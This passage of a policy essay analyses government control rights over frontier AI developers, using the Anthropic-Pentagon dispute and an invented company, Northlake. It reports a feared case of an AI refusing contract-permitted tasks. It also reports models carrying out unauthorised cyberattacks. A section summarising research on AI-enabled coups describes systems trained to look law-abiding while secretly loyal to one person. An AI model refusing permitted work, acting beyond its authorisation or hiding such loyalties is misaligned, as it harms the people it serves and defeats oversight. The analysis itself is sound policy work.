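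On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It also held that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces limits on its product is not the kind of supply chain risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

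The judges also stressed different technical facts, which can both be correct. Lin found that Anthropic could not see or block what the department did with Claude once it was installed. The Washington majority pointed to restrictions that Anthropic builds into the model before it is installed.

For now the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but this ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona (2026), *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge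 DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon's supporters argue that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses its tools. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason for the department to choose another supplier, which Lin said it was free to do and Amodei had offered to help with. But this argument does not explain why contractors should stop unrelated business with Anthropic. OpenAI says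 its Pentagon contracts also forbid mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Unless OpenAI's wording differs in some important way, these limits alone cannot have made Anthropic unacceptable.

The government put all this pressure on Anthropic as a customer, and it could have done more as a part-owner. If it had held half the board seats, its directors could have tried to remove the two restrictions and keep the company from suing. A golden share that covered fundraising would have let officials withhold consent to Anthropic's next share issue until the company gave in. A statute that creates a safety veto could guard against this by forbidding the holder to make consent conditional on the company weakening a safeguard. The statute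 would also have to let the company sue if the holder broke that rule.

### Control of advanced AI as a way to seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a worse abuse, in which one person or a small group might use AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey, but AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking could replace many of them.

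"AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power" describes three ways a coup could happen. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey one person. Someone could train AI systems to appear law-abiding but secretly serve one person. Or a few officials or executives could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan and carry out a coup.

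The last danger depends partly on how many copies of a system its owner can run. By one estimate, the largest AI company will have computers capable of about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. If a system that matches a human expert needs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, the range of estimates for the human brain, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies.

Some control rights would add more to this danger than others. A veto over foreign sales or transfers of weights would add little, because it would not let officials use the model. A majority of the board seats would add the most, because directors could order the company to train a model that served particular officials. The danger of a veto over releases is less obvious, but if officials may test a model before release and then refuse consent, the government can use it while no one else can. This did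 not happen with GPT-5.6, which some outside organisations could use throughout the 13-day delay, but a veto with no deadline would allow it.

A golden share could help a president who planned a coup, even though he already commands the armed forces. He would also need the AI systems, and a company might resist an open seizure more strongly than a request from an official whose consent it needs every month.

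The main objection to worrying about government control is that private control is even less accountable. Voters can replace a president and judges can overrule a defence secretary, as Lin did, but no outsider can vote out Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk, who control Meta and SpaceX through their own shares. Sanders and Schneier prefer other remedies to a government stake, but they consider the concentration of power and wealth among technology owners the most urgent risk from AI. Davidson and colleagues also think company leaders are the most likely source of secret loyalties. Without any employee having to know, a chief executive could tell the AI systems that build the next model to make it secretly loyal.

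This is a strong argument against leaving everything to founders, but a much weaker one for giving the power to one official. Elections are years apart, and the Washington court took more than six months to rule on Anthropic's petition, whereas a company can release a model or copy its weights in a day. A government that used AI to seize power could also abolish the elections and ignore the courts that were supposed to restrain it.

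Davidson and colleagues would rather spread the power out. They want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and avoid a single national AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. They want developers to let several independent groups test and use their best models, and to protect those models even from the developers' own senior executives. US Steel's charter instead concentrates power by giving the consent right to Donald Trump by name.

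To spread the power of a safety veto, a release could require the consent of both the company's own safety committee and a public body, so that either could block it. This would make a reckless release less likely, but it would not stop either side from secretly using a model it had refused to release, because secret use needs nobody's consent unless the law requires it. The law would therefore also have to give outside auditors and the legislature's own experts access to a model before anyone in the company or the government uses it.

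## One safety veto written in three forms: a worked comparison

Northlake is an invented frontier AI developer, a Delaware company with its headquarters and main data centres in the United States. Suppose the US government wants a right that requires Northlake to get government consent before it transfers the weights of its most capable models (those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations) abroad or dissolves its board's safety committee.

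The government could secure this right through an agreement in which Northlake promises to ask the Commerce Department before making either decision. It could instead use a golden share, with Northlake's charter giving the commerce secretary a veto over both decisions. Or Congress could pass a statute that forbids both decisions unless Congress approves a waiver. Because of *Chadha*, each waiver would require a new act of Congress, unlike the parliamentary consent used in Norway and Finland. Neither the agreement nor the charter lists grounds on which officials may refuse.

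The five events in the table are also invented.

| Event | Agreement | Golden share | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new administration wants to waive the right | It writes a letter | It consents in writing | It needs an act of Congress, or it stops enforcing the ban |
| A foreign merger offer expires in three weeks | Officials can consent in time | Officials can consent in time | The merger can go ahead, but the weights stay |
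| Northlake reincorporates elsewhere | The promise normally survives | The veto may disappear if the charter is badly drafted | The ban on transfers still applies |
| An official will consent only if Northlake removes safeguards | Northlake has little protection | Northlake has little protection | The official cannot consent alone, but the president can make the same demand |
| The compute threshold becomes obsolete | Northlake must agree to a new one | Northlake's board and shareholders must agree | Congress must amend the act |

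### A new administration and a three-week deadline

Officials have as much freedom under the golden share as under the agreement. A new commerce secretary could consent to every future transfer in a single document, leaving the share in place but without effect. A president can also change who decides. Trump's letter naming an under secretary to exercise the US Steel share qualified the appointment with the words "Unless I direct otherwise".

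Under the statute, the administration could announce that it will not enforce the ban, as happened with TikTok. Relying on that announcement would still be risky for Northlake, because the federal government normally has five years to sue for a civil penalty. That is longer than a presidential term, so a later administration could penalise a transfer that this one tolerated.

The right does not cover a sale of the company, so the merger offer raises a problem only if the buyer insists on moving the weights to its own data centres or abolishing the committee. Under an agreement or a golden share, officials could consent within three weeks, though they would have little time to check the buyer's security.

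Congress would almost certainly miss the deadline. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in September 2026, amid loud calls for AI legislation, the House had one week left before a break lasting until after the midterm elections. But the buyer could drop its conditions, or sign in time and move the weights only if Congress later approved. Nippon Steel took 18 months to complete its purchase of US Steel, so a short deadline usually applies to signing, not closing.

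The statute would do more damage to ordinary business. A developer with foreign customers may want to run its models in foreign data centres, and requiring an act of Congress for each data centre would be unreasonable.

### A new legal home

A Delaware company can become a Nevada company, a step called conversion, if the holders of a majority of the votes approve. The Trade Desk, an advertising company, proposed this in 2024. Its chief executive controlled about 49% of the votes, and its charter required a two-thirds vote to amend certain provisions. In *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc.* (Justia), a shareholder argued that the conversion also needed two-thirds because the new charter would conflict with those provisions. The judge, Vice Chancellor Fioravanti, held that a simple majority was enough because the two-thirds requirement did not cover conversions.

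A few extra words can extend a charter veto to mergers. In 1998 the company Avatex planned to merge into a subsidiary, which would have ended its charter and turned its preferred shares into common stock. The charter gave holders of one series of preferred stock a vote on any harmful amendment or repeal "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Delaware's Supreme Court held that these words entitled them to vote on the merger, according to LexPlug's *Elliott Associates, L.P. v. Avatex Corp*. US Steel's charter has similar wording, which Techdirt quotes. Northlake's should too, and it should also name conversions explicitly. Otherwise founders with a majority of the votes might remove the veto by converting the company into a Nevada corporation.

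The agreement would survive a conversion, because the company keeps its contracts. It is weakest if the company sells the weights to an affiliate that never signed. The statute could cover anyone who holds the weights in the United States, wherever the company is incorporated. But if Northlake became a foreign company, foreign law would govern its board, and the ban on dissolving the committee would be harder to enforce.

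### A threat to withhold consent

Suppose Northlake wants to copy a model to a data centre in Canada, and a Commerce official will consent only if Northlake drops its limits on domestic surveillance. The Pentagon put similar pressure on Anthropic without holding any control right. Northlake could sue, but it could not use the data centre in the meantime. It would also have to prove why the official refused, and neither the agreement nor the charter requires him to give a reason.

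A private assurance that officials will behave well is worth little here. *The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman*, a Hindustan Times editorial against a government stake in OpenAI, argues that no politician's promise will protect AI firms from interference, because politicians follow polls and interest groups.

Under the statute, the official cannot demand something in return for consent, but the president can, because he can refuse to sign the act that approves the transfer. He would have to refuse in public and against a majority of both houses, which makes such a demand harder for him but does not rule it out.

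### An obsolete threshold

Suppose that better training methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. After two years, a developer could use about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, a ninth of the threshold, to match a model that once took 10²⁶. Northlake could send the new model's weights abroad without asking anyone.

Under the agreement, the government would need Northlake's signature to lower the number. Under the golden share, it would need the votes of Northlake's board and shareholders. Northlake would have good reason to refuse or to ask for something in return. Congress might take years to amend the statute, but Northlake could not block the change. The agreement and the charter could avoid the problem by adopting whatever threshold a regulation sets, if Northlake accepts this at the start.

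### Dividing the right between statute and regulation

These results suggest putting the holder, the protected decisions and the waiver procedure in a statute, and the technical thresholds in regulations that officials must review by fixed dates. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, partly follows this pattern. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines that risk by the kind of incident, such as a cyberattack without human oversight, and by a scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. It sets the compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. An under secretary would have to review the threshold at least every two years, and could change it by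 regulation with at least 180 days' notice.

But the under secretary could only raise the threshold. Raising it helps when cheap computing brings harmless models above the line. The EU has this problem with a threshold from 2023 that tens of models would soon pass, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Raising the threshold does not help when better methods bring dangerous models below the line, as at Northlake. A safety veto needs the reverse rule, under which officials could only lower the threshold.

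The power to update a threshold may also go unused. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law. Bertuzzi reported that, as of April 2026, it had not committed to doing so, although experts and governments had asked it to. A statute could attach a consequence to a missed review, for example by automatically halving the threshold. Developers would then press the regulator to complete its review on time, whereas under a fixed threshold they may gain from delay.

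The regulator also needs staff. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a LessWrong post, criticises the bill on this point. The bill makes the under secretary responsible for writing the rules and licensing outside assessors, but it creates that position in its list of definitions and has no section on the office.

For Northlake, regulations could set a security standard for foreign data centres. A transfer to a site that met the standard and stayed under Northlake's sole control would need only notice to the government. Any other transfer would need an act of Congress. The statute itself should require sole control, because otherwise a friendly regulator could approve a site run by the foreign buyer.

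The two protected decisions should also have different waiver procedures, because a later board can re-establish a committee but nobody can recall weights. The secretary could therefore be allowed to waive the committee rule after 60 days' notice to Congress. The rule should cover the committee's powers and membership as well as its existence, since Northlake could otherwise keep the committee and fill it with the chief executive's allies.

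### Expiry dates, reasons and courts

A sunset clause can end a single order or the whole power. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a provisional order lapses within 45 days and a final one within 90, and the secretary can renew a final order only by making a new finding based on current facts. This keeps an emergency measure from becoming permanent just because nobody acts to end it. Automatic expiry suits an order delaying a release, because the company loses time while the order lasts. It would be a poor fit for a ban on moving weights, because Northlake could wait for an official to miss the renewal date and then make a transfer that can't be undone.

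Having the whole power expire on a fixed date carries a larger risk in the United States. In 1832 Congress voted to extend the charter of the Second Bank of the United States, but President Jackson vetoed the bill, and the charter ran out in 1836. A president who disliked a safety veto could also block its renewal, unless two-thirds of each house voted to override him or her. It would be safer to require Congress to review the safety veto every few years and keep it in force unless Congress repealed it.

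Sunset clauses can also disappear during drafting. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have blocked state AI laws for three years. Their July bill blocks state rules on listed safety subjects, such as audits and incident reports, with no end date.

The bill has stronger rules on publishing reasons. The secretary must publish each final order, renewal and rescission, and must explain any redactions. Congress receives every order within three days, including provisional ones, which need not be made public. For a right like the one over Northlake, consent is usually the dangerous decision, so the duty to publish reasons should cover every consent as well as every refusal, and the reasons should appear early enough for someone to object before the weights leave.

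Proposals differ on whether the government should act before or after a court has ruled. Under the House bill, the secretary acts first. The company can request a hearing at which the secretary must justify the order, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Except for constitutional claims, it can go to court only after a final order. Anthropic has drafted a bill under which only federal judges in Washington could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were also discussing a role for the courts in blocking releases.

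Anthropic's version would better protect a company against an official who makes improper demands. But Northlake could copy its weights abroad before the court ruled, so the ban on transfers should stay in force until the court decides.

A consent is harder to challenge. Members of a dissolved safety committee could probably sue because they would have lost their posts, but a transfer of weights might not give anyone the right to sue.

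### Keeping the money apart from the veto

India's electronics ministry has conflicting roles. It writes the country's AI rules and runs the programme that subsidises computing, while government departments buy from subsidised firms. The government was also expected to take 1–2% of the start-up Sarvam in return for a subsidy covering 40% of a computing bill of about 2.5 billion rupees, according to The Indian Express' *The Indian government should not invest in AI companies*. If it did, government purchases from Sarvam would raise the value of the state's own shares.

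Kalash would keep public shares in a separate fund, outside any ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI. If the fund had board seats at all, independent people with a narrow financial mandate would hold them. He does not propose a safety veto and does not want the state to become a "gatekeeper" of companies it partly owns. A veto in a separate statute would fit most of his design, as long as the fund had no part in using it.

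If the Commerce Department held both the veto and shares in Northlake, an official who refused a transfer would also have to account for any fall in the shares' value. If a separate fund held the shares, its managers would report the loss but have no say in the refusal. The president would still have an interest in both, and after *Slaughter* he could probably dismiss the people in charge of either.

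According to the Hoover Institution, the law governing Canada's national pension fund is better protected because changing it takes broad agreement among the provinces and the federal government. Congress cannot bind itself in that way. The institution adds that even Norway's fund, worth about $2 trillion, faces political disputes over which companies to exclude. After an AI accident, voters would probably demand that an American fund use its votes. That is a reason to suspend those votes by law rather than rely on the managers' restraint.

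A tax would separate money from control more completely. Sanders and Schneier mention Senator Warren's proposal for an excise tax on data centres' energy use. Revenue would depend on the amount of computing that companies do, so the Treasury would lose revenue from a long pause in training but not from a fall in Northlake's share price.

#### A general law on government equity

Lawfare suggests that Congress could pass a modern version of the Government Corporation Control Act, setting out when the government may take shares in companies and how it must govern them. The law could require the government to hold every stake in a separate fund with its votes suspended, so that officials did not have to negotiate these terms with each company. It could also include a sunset clause, as the law behind the 2008 bank rescues did.

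Some supporters of a single fund want an active one. FPRI's *America Incorporated* (2025) argues that managing a growing collection of stakes case by case "becomes untenable". It proposes a dedicated fund that would serve the government's industrial priorities and reinvest its gains in new companies. Its managers would have a reason to favour fast growth at an AI developer, which is the conflict Kalash wants to avoid.

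A law about equity might also not cover the veto, because the US Steel share has no economic value and Northlake's agreement involves no share. To cover both, the law would have to apply to any consent right the government obtains over a company, whatever its form. An expiry date that made sense for the shares would be wrong for a veto over weights, so the law would need separate rules for each.

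### The case for leaving everything flexible

Two years ago the public knew AI mainly for simple tasks such as finding information and making images, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Today's models solve complex problems on their own and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. If Congress had listed the decisions to protect in 2024, it would probably have covered releases but missed agents working inside the company. It might then have been slow to legislate again.

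Informal arrangements can cover dangers that nobody listed in advance. Officials delayed GPT-5.6 without a statute that named the model or the risk, and President Trump says existing powers are adequate, according to Reuters. Legislation can also rule out such arrangements. Under the FRONTIER Act, any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's own procedure. A formal order with findings and hearings could then replace an informal request to wait, which a company might accept within a day.

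This is a good argument against putting technical details in a statute and against treating any list of protected decisions as complete, but it is less convincing about waivers. Someone who is unsure how dangerous a model is should want to keep the option of deciding later, which is lost once they consent to let the weights leave. Refusal and consent therefore need different rules. An official could have broad power to stop a transfer at once but need the legislature's approval to allow one.

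Delay can also cause irreversible harm. If a fire or an attack threatened Northlake's data centres, the company might have to move its only copy of a model to an allied country within hours. A statute could permit this if the developer kept sole control, told the government at once and deleted the foreign copy within a fixed time. Officials would find it difficult to verify the deletion, so it would be better to require a second secure site inside the country beforehand.
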